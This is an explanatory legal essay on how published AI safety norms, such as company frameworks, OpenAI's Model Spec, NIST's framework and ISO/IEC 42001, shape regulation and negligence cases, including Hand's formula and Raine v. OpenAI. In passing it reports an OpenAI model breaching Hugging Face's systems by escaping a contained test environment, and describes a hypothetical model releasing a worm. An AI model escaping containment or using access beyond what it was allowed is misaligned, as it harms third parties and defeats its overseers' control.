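# How published AI safety norms and standards influence regulators and courts

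## What counts as a published safety norm, and what counts as influence

AI developers, standards organisations and governments publish a growing number of texts on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. These range from a company's account of its own testing to fifty-page international standards, and most are not legally binding when published. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, counted twelve companies that published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025. It found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into legal duties. A voluntary text can affect the law in several ways, and a court may rely on such a text even if no legislature has adopted it.

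A published safety norm is a public text, by any author, on how an AI developer should or will act to prevent harm. The definition covers both binding and non-binding texts because wording from a company's plan can later become part of a statute. It excludes confidential test protocols and private instructions to staff.

### Five kinds of norm

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its strongest models for severe risks and for the safeguards each level of risk requires. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. If a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, it is rated "High" and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release. If it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, it is rated "Critical" and the safeguards must also cover development. Other companies' plans are similar.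 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards on deployment, nine set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development.

Statements within a single safety framework can differ greatly in how firmly they commit the developer. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the whole policy as voluntary but requires itself to publish periodic Risk Reports. It calls the goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments". The policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic hopes to promote but declines to follow unilaterally. A regulator who wants to hold the company to its policy must therefore establish which kind of statement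 is at issue and which version applied at the time. The changelog lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

Rules for model behaviour apply to what the product does. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to respond and whose instructions should prevail when they conflict. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Some rules rank below others. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override some principles and that context alone can displace the weakest defaults. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people and changed parts of the Spec where they disagreed with it. Anyone can compare the rules with a model's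 answers, but a mismatch proves less than it might seem to, because OpenAI warns that the Spec describes behaviour it aspires to and that its models do not yet fully reflect it, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported.

Joint pledges are short statements that several companies make together, usually at a government's invitation, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Because they are short, they tend to be imprecise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the 2023 pledges contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept its word, so they had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to grade the companies.

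Technical standards come from organisations that specialise in writing them. The best-known American example is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a federal agency that does not regulate companies. Congress directed it to produce the framework in a 2020 statute, and NIST released the text in January 2023 after workshops and public comment on several drafts. Its core is a set of four functions:

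- Govern: assign responsibility for AI risk and set the organisation's policies.
- Map: establish where and how a system will operate and what could go wrong there.
- Measure: analyse and track those risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat first, and treat them.

Governing applies across the whole organisation, while the other three functions apply to particular systems at particular stages of their life. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories but sets no pass mark, and it intends the framework for voluntary use in any sector. It has since added supplements for particular uses, called profiles, including one for generative AI in 2024. The main text is now under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A law or contract that names only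 "the NIST framework" may therefore refer to a text that an administration can change.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), international bodies whose national members take part in drafting through technical committees. They published it in December 2023 as the first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation controls its AI work (ISO/IEC, 2023). Organisations of any size can use the standard, whether they build AI or only buy it. To conform, an organisation must assess the risks and impact of its AI systems, decide how to treat the risks, audit itself, report the results to management and correct any problems. ISO/IEC deliberately left out specific guidance on management processes, so two conforming firms can handle the same hazard in different ways.

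Outside auditors can certify an organisation against 42001, and ISO/IEC (2025) issued a companion standard, 42006, with requirements for certifying bodies. Certification covers the organisation's routines and does not establish that a particular model is safe, which matters whenever a company offers a certificate to a court or regulator as proof of care.

An officially sponsored code is a text in which experts and companies convened by a public authority spell out what a law or policy calls for. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came about because formal standard-setting could not meet the AI Act's short timetable.

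| Kind and example | Author | Precision | How outsiders can check it | Sanction of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework (Responsible Scaling Policy) | One developer | Mixed: duties beside goals and recommendations | Mostly from the developer's own reports | None; the developer can amend it |
| Rules for model behaviour (Model Spec) | One developer | Detailed, with many defaults that users can override | By testing the model | None |
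| Joint pledge (Seoul commitments) | Several developers, with host governments | Usually low | With difficulty, unless signatories disclose what they did | None beyond loss of reputation |
| Technical standard (NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001) | A public agency, or committees of national standards bodies | High on process, low on required results | NIST: from the firm's own account. ISO/IEC: by audit | NIST: none. ISO/IEC: refusal or loss of a certificate |
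| Officially sponsored code (EU Code of Practice) | Experts under a public authority, with industry taking part | Set duties, with much discretion over how to meet them | Through the authority that enforces the underlying law | None for declining to sign; the statute carries the penalties |

### Soft law and why governments choose it

Most of these texts are soft law, which Gary Marchant describes in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* as setting out substantive expectations that a government cannot directly enforce. Hard law means statutes and regulations. Public authorities, as well as companies, create soft law. Marchant, who teaches law at Arizona State University, and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 AI soft-law programmes and found that governments were the most common founders. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the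 Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant said he was surprised by how many of the programmes public authorities had set up and led.

The main attraction of soft law is speed. Marchant recalls people insisting some fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology; when he wrote, the United States still had no statute specific to it. A mistake in a guideline is also less serious than one in a statute. BIICL's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* compares soft law to a "living laboratory" where officials can try out transparency rules or audits before they legislate. Guidelines can also apply across borders, which statutes generally don't. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Japan's preference for guidelines is partly political, since they let the government respond to a new technology without waiting for parliament.

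A further reason applies to countries that host no leading developer. They have little power over the models they must govern, which foreign companies build and which they can neither license nor tax. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the provisions in force or otherwise in place in nineteen such countries and the European Union at the end of July 2026. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The paper is a working draft, but the proportion is low enough that moderate corrections would still leave most provisions outside binding law.

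The drawback of soft law is weak enforcement. About two-thirds of the programmes in Marchant's collection had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. He found that soft law works better when people see it as legitimate and when it is enforced indirectly. For example, top scientific journals refuse stem cell research unless the researchers can show that they followed the field's standards. He considers AI a hard case because some of the guidelines would reduce the profits of the companies that are supposed to follow them.

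### Influence and how to test for it

A published norm influences a legislator, regulator or judge when that official does something they would not have done, or would have done differently, without the text. This influence takes four forms.

A voluntary norm can become part of the law through codification, in which lawmakers or regulators write it into a statute or regulation. Incorporation by reference is a lighter method, in which the legislature refers to a standard by name instead of copying its text. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) discusses this method as a way to align rules across countries.

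A norm may also serve as evidence in court. In a negligence case, the judge or jury must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the plaintiff may offer the industry's published practices to show what care other firms thought necessary. Marchant expects courts to reason this way about well-established AI principles, and so does Peter Wildeford in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, but neither cited an AI case in which a court had done so.

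The third form is the promise, or representation. This is a statement to the public or to customers that can be unlawful if it is misleading and material, meaning important enough to affect people's decisions. Who wrote the standard matters a great deal here, because a company is not usually responsible for meeting someone else's standard unless it has claimed to follow it.

Finally, a norm may set what a regulator expects. An agency with broad existing powers can, without a new statute, use a standard as a benchmark when it advises firms or chooses whom to investigate.

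The test is easiest to apply to promises, because without the promise there would be nothing to call misleading. It is much harder to apply to the wording of laws. METR printed passages from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute on the most capable AI models, next to passages from company frameworks. The passages are clearly similar, since both rely on capability thresholds. But METR also reports that it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, before any company had published one, so similar wording alone cannot show whether the legislators learned from the companies or both drew on the same researchers.

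A norm and a law can also agree because the same event prompted both. The Austin Dam in Pennsylvania collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, and Wildeford credits the disaster with the state's first dam safety law. If an engineers' society had issued inspection rules in the weeks after the collapse, and the statute had then required the same inspections, the legislators might still have passed the same law without the society's rules, in response to the collapse itself. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, and OpenAI afterwards began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, though it denied that the breach was the only reason. A statute that later imposed similar controls could likewise owe more to the breach than to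 the rewritten framework.

Regulation can also influence norms, because companies sometimes adopt a standard when they expect regulation and hope to avoid it. Marchant gives this as a reason why soft law can work for self-driving cars. If a legislature then decides not to act because of the industry's promises, the norm has influenced it even though no statute has changed. An author's intention to influence others doesn't establish that it did. Anthropic wrote that the governance of AI risk should be "exportable", which shows that it wanted others to adopt the approach, but not whether anyone did so because of the company.

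Better evidence of influence comes from what officials say and write. A judge may rely on the norm in written reasons, or a committee may cite it when explaining a bill. A draft may change soon after the norm appears and include an unusual phrase from it. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for companies, in which signatories publish reports that would clarify whether a pledge changed what they did.

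### How to read a court case

Statutes are laws that a legislature enacts. Common law is the rules that judges develop by deciding disputes. Lower courts must follow the decisions of the courts above them. Negligence law in the United States is mostly common law, and each state has its own, so a decision by California's highest court on reasonable care does not bind a court in Texas.

A law doesn't have to mention AI to apply to it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the legal scholar Urs Gasser's observation that the legal system's default response to new technology is for courts to adapt existing common law and statutes. Agencies do the same. Wildeford recounts that when a political consultant used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting, the Federal Communications Commission relied on a 1991 statute about prerecorded calls, and the consultant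 faced a $6 million fine.

A civil case opens with a complaint, which contains the plaintiff's unproven allegations about what the defendant did and which law that conduct broke. The defendant will often ask the judge to dismiss the case. At this point, called the pleading stage, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they state a claim that the law recognises. If the claim survives, the parties enter discovery and must hand over relevant documents, which often reveal a company's internal practice for the first time. A ruling on the merits decides whether the claim succeeds, and comes later, at trial or when the judge finds that no important fact is in dispute.

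Many cases never get that far because the parties settle, often with a payment and usually without the defendant admitting anything. A settlement may show what each side feared, but it creates no precedent, and no court has decided who was right.

A holding is a court's answer to a legal question that it had to resolve to decide the case. Suppose a plaintiff alleges that a developer promised in its safety framework to test every model before release and then skipped the tests, and the judge refuses to dismiss the case. The judge has held only that the plaintiff may win if she proves what she alleges. The judge has found no facts, though news reports may suggest that the court found the company in breach of its own policy. The ruling can still count as influence if the complaint would have failed without the framework, because the framework then changed what the judge did.

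## Industry custom as a measure of reasonable care

Anyone seeking compensation from an AI developer for an injury in the United States will usually have to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Stricter rules cover defective products, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Industry practice bears on one of the four things a plaintiff must prove in a negligence case, which is that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

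### The four parts of a negligence claim

The plaintiff must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains the parts, which are:

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to take care. Courts now define this so broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, that defendants seldom dispute it.
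- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same position.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises, usually bodily harm or damage to property. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue him for negligence.

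In a negligence case, industry norms bear on breach, the question of whether the developer took reasonable care. Few statutes specify how carefully a developer must test or guard a model, so the plaintiff has to persuade a jury of what a prudent developer would have done. She can use expert testimony, evidence of what other developers do, or a standards body's recommendations. According to Choi, even an unpaid hobbyist has to know what a reasonably prudent modeller would know, though nobody has to adopt cutting-edge research before the field has established it. How widely developers have adopted a practice therefore matters a good deal.

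If a legislature has required a specific precaution, failing to take it can prove breach by itself, under a rule called negligence per se. Departing from a voluntary norm is not enough to prove breach, and a jury may reject the norm as a measure of reasonable care.

### Two cases about barges

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of two tugs should have equipped them with radios. In March 1928 the tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and two of the barges sank. A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and its evening forecast predicted strong winds. Neither tug received it because the only radios on board were the masters' own and did not work. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of the milder morning forecast. One of the two masters testified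 that he would also have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast.

That testimony helped to prove causation. On breach, Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs liable even though only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the crew could get its warnings no other way. Hand wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts ultimately decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that a firm must take them even if everyone else neglects them.

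Hand did not strictly need to go that far to decide the case, because he also found that there was "no custom at all" on radios. Some tugs had them and others did not. The holding is therefore narrower than the famous passage. It allows a court to side with the more careful firms where practice is divided. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that going without a radio was common practice, which makes the case look like a stronger precedent against custom than it was. The narrower holding may be more useful for AI, since developers' practices are divided too.

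Hand stated his reasoning in general form in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug readjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the attendant who should have been watching it had been ashore for twenty-one hours, and nobody noticed the leak.

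The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for the sinking. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. He left open whether an attendant also had to stay aboard at night, and suggested that custom might decide that question rather than be just one piece of evidence among others.

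A federal court decided both cases under maritime law, so the decisions do not bind a state judge in an ordinary negligence case. American courts and law schools still rely on them widely.

### Applying the formula to a model release

Suppose a developer's testers find a weakness in a new model's safeguards shortly before release. Repairing it would delay the release at a cost of $2 million. If the developer releases the model unrepaired, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone will exploit the weakness and cause a loss of $5 billion. The expected loss is 0.001 × $5 billion, or $5 million, which is more than the cost of the delay. Releasing the model without the repair is therefore negligent under the formula, even if no rival would have waited.

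The calculation assumes that the repair removes the whole risk. If it removed only a third, the delay would cost $2 million and save about $1.7 million in expected loss, so the developer could reasonably go ahead without it. The result also depends heavily on the probability. The two sides of the formula are equal at 0.04 per cent, and nobody has the accident records needed to distinguish 0.04 per cent from 0.1 per cent for a new kind of model, so each side's expert would offer a different figure at trial.

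Published norms can help a jury here because they are evidence about the formula's inputs as well as about common practice. If three rivals routinely delay releases to make similar repairs, a developer can evidently bear the burden. If developers' own safety frameworks describe the hazard, a defendant will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that companies' acknowledgements that others might misuse their models tend to support a finding that the misuse was foreseeable.

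The burden may also be larger than the developer's own costs. Ramakrishnan argues for negligence over stricter forms of liability partly because it can account for a model's benefits to people other than its developer. If the delayed model would have helped software companies find and fix flaws, a defendant could argue that the delay would have cost the public far more than $2 million. A plaintiff would answer that the delay would only have postponed those benefits by a few weeks.

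A finding of negligence also deters less than the formula implies. A company cannot pay more than it has, as van der Merwe and his co-authors note. In the example, a developer with $1 billion in assets faces an expected payment of at most $1 million, half the cost of the delay. The omission would still be negligent, but on these figures the developer would save money by taking the risk.

### What the Restatement says about custom

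The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. They bind nobody, but courts often follow them. The Restatement (Third) of Torts treats custom as evidence for either side:

- If a firm departs from what others in like circumstances do, and the departure increases the risk, this is evidence of negligence. The jury may still find that the firm took reasonable care.
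- If a firm follows the custom, this is evidence of care. The jury may still find the firm negligent.

Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Choi expects compliance with official guidelines to be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but not automatic proof. Unless a legislature has said otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

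Professionals such as doctors and lawyers are an exception. They meet the standard of care if they follow an established practice of their profession, even one that most of their colleagues reject. Choi thinks this standard is arguably a better fit for AI, because methods are changing quickly and it would be hard to define a single reasonable practice for so many kinds of firms and uses. If courts adopted it, industry norms would matter far more than they do under the Restatement's general rule, mostly to defendants' advantage. A developer that followed one of several accepted approaches to testing would meet the standard, and a jury could not easily find the whole field too lax.

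### The argument that voluntary standards already have legal force

Kierans and colleagues claim that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law. Broken into steps, their argument is:

1. A norm exists that tells developers to take a certain precaution.
2. The norm is common in the industry, or experts endorse it.
3. The norm addresses the risk that led to the injury.
4. A court will admit the norm as evidence of reasonable care and give it weight.

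Kierans and colleagues argue that a developer that ignored a norm a court would find reasonable has probably breached its duty of care. Their main example is suggested action GV-1.3-007 in NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI, which is to devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk. They presume that a court would find this reasonable because NIST has a reputation for even-handedness and consulted stakeholders. Many leading developers did not appear to have such a plan, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that many may already be in breach of at least one duty of care.

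The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. A court may hear evidence of a NIST recommendation without being obliged to follow it, and the authors concede that such standards are "not automatically binding". They also describe the companies as having committed to following NIST's standards, but the White House pledge they quote is a promise to work on sharing information, and it cites the NIST framework as an example of a forum for developing shared standards. A company can take part in a forum without promising to adopt every standard it produces. Van der Merwe and colleagues make the more modest claim that tort law already applies to AI developers and that industry standards can strongly influence how courts apply it.

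Kierans and colleagues' claim that most developers have no plans for halting development relies on a 2024 source and needs updating. METR later found that eight of twelve companies' safety frameworks gave conditions for halting development, which weakens the charge that most developers ignore NIST's recommendation. The finding also strengthens the argument from custom against the other four companies, since a plaintiff could now show that most of their peers had done what NIST suggested.

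### Whether a custom exists among so few firms

Eight companies out of twelve may not amount to a custom. Customs in shipping or building grew out of the conduct of many firms over many years, while Ramakrishnan names only five developers in describing the handful that dominate the most advanced work. In a group that small, two companies could change the majority practice by revising their safety frameworks in the same month. A court would have to decide which version of the custom applied when the defendant acted, and by trial most of the frameworks might have changed again.

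*The T.J. Hooper* offers a reply, because a single towing line's use of radios was enough to show that they were practical. The plaintiff needed evidence that a precaution was available and cheap and that some prudent people thought it necessary, but did not have to prove a custom. Hand gave particular weight to the masters of the other tows, whom he called impartial experts, because they had faced the same weather and had chosen to shelter before any lawsuit could influence their judgment.

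A plaintiff in an AI case may find similar evidence. Ramakrishnan reports that in 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of a powerful model because it could carry out cyberattacks. If another developer released a comparable model without delay and a criminal used it to attack a hospital, the hospital could offer Anthropic's decision as evidence that the risk was recognisable and that waiting was feasible. The defendant would argue that Anthropic had its own commercial reasons or that the two models differed. Both arguments concern how much weight the evidence deserves, and a jury can consider them.

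Choi thinks a small field may also help the plaintiff because its developers are likely to agree broadly on standard practices. The community of AI developers is relatively small, and commercially successful models use similar methods and a narrow set of designs. He contrasts AI with ordinary software, where decades of attempts to define reasonable development practice have failed.

### Whether the norms are precise enough

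A more serious difficulty is that many of the norms leave the important decisions to the developer. Choi criticises the NIST framework for listing broad values, such as safety, fairness and privacy, while leaving metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". NIST acknowledges a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. The companies' safety frameworks also differ, and some set no capability thresholds.

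NIST recommends having a plan for halting development but does not say which risks are unacceptable. This limits what a plaintiff can prove. The recommendation is specific enough to use against a developer with no plan, but it is of little use against one whose plan sets the threshold too high. Inadequate plans will probably be more common than missing ones, and a plaintiff challenging an inadequate plan needs an expert who can explain why its threshold was unreasonable for the model in question. The recommendation may help the expert explain what a plan is for, but most of the argument has to come from the expert's own analysis.

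The jurors who hear that analysis will usually have no training in machine learning. They may find a published checklist easier to apply than two experts' rival estimates of probability, which could give a NIST document more influence than NIST intended. Or they may give too much credit to a company that can produce a long policy. A standard based on professional custom would reduce the problem because jurors would ask what the field accepts. Specialists would still have to testify in open court about their industry's practices, which Choi counts as an advantage because it would make them more transparent.

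The norm must also address the kind of harm at issue in the case. Safety frameworks deal mainly with severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, while many of the first injury suits concern chatbots and users in distress. A plaintiff whose son died after long conversations with a chatbot needs a norm about vulnerable users, and she gains little by showing that the developer had no plan for a model that could help make a pathogen.

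Industry norms would fit much more closely in a case like the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's model escaped from a contained test environment. Van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical two years earlier, in which a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. Norms on containing models during tests would be directly relevant to whether such a developer had taken reasonable care.

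### When duty or causation fails first

Evidence of an industry norm does not help a plaintiff whose negligence claim fails on another element, such as duty. Duty is seldom an obstacle when someone has suffered physical harm, but courts impose a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone, even if the developer ignored industry standards. He proposes that courts extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person had done it.

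A court can accept that a custom exists and still find no duty to follow it. In the New York case *Trimarco v. Klein*, a tenant sued over ordinary glass in a shower enclosure. According to the extract in Open Casebook, the intermediate appeals court was willing to assume that landlords customarily replaced such glass with shatterproof glass, but held that the owners had no duty to do so because they had not learned of the danger from the tenant or from an earlier accident in the building. New York's highest court reversed the decision in 1982 and ordered a new trial.

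Misuse by third parties raises a similar problem. If a criminal uses a model to steal, the developer will argue that the criminal's choice breaks the chain of causation. Courts now tend to accept this argument only where the misuse was unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability was undesirable, and van der Merwe and his co-authors expect states to differ over AI in the same way.

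A plaintiff must also show that the precaution would have made a difference. The master of the *Montrose* said that he would have sought shelter if he had heard the forecast. A plaintiff who complains that a developer had no plan to halt development must show that a reasonable plan would have covered the model and that the developer would have stopped in time to prevent her injury. She may not even know that AI was involved, since someone whose bank password has been stolen, for example, rarely learns what tools the thief used.

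Under Ramakrishnan's proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine," a plaintiff could put the question of breach to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide. She would not need an industry norm to do this. The norm would matter more to the defendant, as evidence that it had taken reasonable care despite the model's behavior.

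### Whether liability discourages developers from setting norms

If lawyers can use a published norm against the companies that helped create it, those companies may prefer to publish less. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of tort liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which he finds especially disturbing because society depends on the same developers to discover them. Norms raise a similar concern, because a company that agrees with its rivals on a demanding test helps create the custom against which a jury will later judge it. A vague commitment is therefore safer for the company than a precise one. How far a company's own rules can be used against it in the same way is a separate question.

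Kierans and colleagues disagree, arguing that thorough documentation protects careful firms. They cite research on civil nuclear power in which judges, attorneys and insurers indicated that good records of governance can significantly reduce an operator's exposure to liability and improve its access to insurance. The comparison is only partly convincing. Nuclear operators have an established regulator and a statutory cap on accident liability, so they have less to fear from their own records than an AI developer with neither.

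A better reply is that silence gives developers limited protection. NIST and other standards bodies can publish norms without the developers' consent, and a plaintiff can rely on those. If developers all lowered their precautions together, following the lower custom would give each of them some evidence of care, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could still find that the whole industry had failed to take reasonable care. However, a court can't easily reconstruct a danger that nobody investigated, so negligence law is less able to correct the incentive to avoid knowledge than the incentive to avoid written standards. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts must have the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

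### No ruling so far

No court appears to have used an industry safety norm to decide whether an AI developer was negligent. In 2024 van der Merwe and his co-authors found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan's article, which covers events up to late July 2026, lists more than a dozen suits over harm from such models but cites only one decision from them, the 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In that order, a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case at the pleading stage, before any finding on whether the company had taken reasonable care. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

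Courts may take a long time to settle whether AI safety norms define reasonable care, because most viable tort claims settle out of court and the rest can last for years or even decades. Until an appeals court reviews a verdict on a developer's care, the claim that they do remains a prediction from older cases. The prediction is plausible because the rule that lets juries consider industry custom applies to industries generally.

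## A developer's own policy as evidence in injury cases

Suppose one chatbot developer requires a trained employee to read, within 24 hours, every conversation that its software flags for threats of violence. No other developer has this rule, so it is not an industry custom. If the employee takes a week to read a flagged conversation and the user shoots someone on the fifth day, the victim's lawyers will still want the jury to see the rule, because the developer knew its product better than any outsider and chose a limit of one day. The rule is weaker evidence of what other careful developers would have done, because the company may have chosen 24 hours out of unusual caution or for marketing.

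### Four uses of a company's rule

A plaintiff can use the rule in four ways:

- Knowledge: a rule about threats of violence is evidence that the developer had recognised the danger, so it can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen the shooting.
- Feasibility: companies seldom adopt rules that they think they cannot follow, so the rule is evidence that a review within a day was possible at a bearable cost. In Hand's formula, it bears on B, the burden of the precaution.
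- Breach of the company's own standard: the plaintiff compares what the company did with what it told its staff to do, and asks the jury to treat the difference as carelessness.
- Negligent undertaking: the plaintiff argues that the developer took on a protective task when it began to review conversations, and had to perform it with reasonable care even if it had been free not to start.

Negligent undertaking can create a duty where none existed, while the other arguments mostly help to prove breach. This matters because American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's violence. The US Supreme Court applied negligent undertaking in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), after a barge ran aground near a Coast Guard lighthouse whose light had allegedly gone out. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but once it did and mariners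 came to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it had failed.

Under the Second Restatement of Torts, someone who performs a protective task carelessly is liable to an injured third party only if the carelessness increased the risk, if someone else owed the victim a duty to perform the task, or if the harm happened because somebody relied on that person to do it. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a man was injured in a collision at a junction where companies had agreed to install traffic signals but had not yet done so. California's highest court held that the companies were not liable because the delay had left the junction no more dangerous than before. A developer that announced a safeguard and never built it could likewise argue that it had not increased the risk.

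### How much weight courts give internal rules

Most American courts let a jury see a company's safety rules but do not let the rules set the legal duty. *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) is the leading California case for admitting them. A police car answering an emergency call had hit another car, and the state's highest court held that the jury should have seen the police department's rules on emergency driving. The court reasoned that an organisation's safety rules reflect an informed judgment about which precautions are practical in its line of work.

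In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), Indiana's highest court limited how juries may use a company's own policy. A customer had slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section, and the trial judge told jurors that Wal-Mart's manual on dealing with spills tended to show what the company itself recognised as ordinary care. Indiana's court accepted the manual as evidence but ordered a new trial because of that instruction. The legal test is what a reasonable person would do, whatever the defendant believed, and a company may ask more of its staff than ordinary care requires. New York's highest court had already gone further in *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), holding that breaking an internal rule that demands more than reasonable care is not even evidence of negligence.

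A few courts have excluded internal rules altogether. Minnesota's highest court gave the classic reason in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), which was that letting a streetcar company's rules count against it would leave a more careful company worse off in court than one that wrote no rules. Virginia's highest court kept a similar exclusion in *Pullen v. Nickens* (1983).

AI developers have the same reason to write fewer rules. But if courts excluded the rules, jurors would have to estimate the burden of a precaution without learning that the defendant had already judged it bearable. The Indiana approach is a reasonable compromise. In the example, the developer could still argue that its 24-hour rule was stricter than necessary and that a three-day review would have been careful enough. It would lose only if the jury independently found a week too long. A lax rule would not protect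 the developer either, just as a lax custom does not protect an industry.

It also matters when the developer adopted the policy. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence with a precaution that the defendant adopted after the injury, though she may use it to prove that the precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. California has a similar rule for negligence cases. The purpose is to avoid discouraging repairs. A plaintiff is therefore usually better off with a policy that was in force before the injury, or with evidence that the company had weakened one.

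### The Model Spec in Raine and Wan

*Raine v. OpenAI* centers on a policy that OpenAI allegedly weakened. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. In October 2025, they amended their complaint to describe changes in OpenAI's published rules. According to the parents, guidelines from 2022 required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first Model Spec required the model not to end or change the conversation when a user raised the subject, but to listen and point the user to help. In February 2025, they allege, OpenAI removed suicide from its list of disallowed content and put it under a softer instruction to take extra care in risky situations.

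If the parents are right about the sequence, it is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger and that a safeguard was feasible. OpenAI had treated conversations about self-harm as dangerous enough to refuse, and a model that had once refused them could presumably have done so again. The sequence is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its own standard, because a model that kept talking to Adam about suicide may have been doing what the newer text allowed, at least until it gave him harmful advice. The parents therefore mainly challenge OpenAI's decision to change the rule, and they cite the Model Spec as a record of how OpenAI designed the product.

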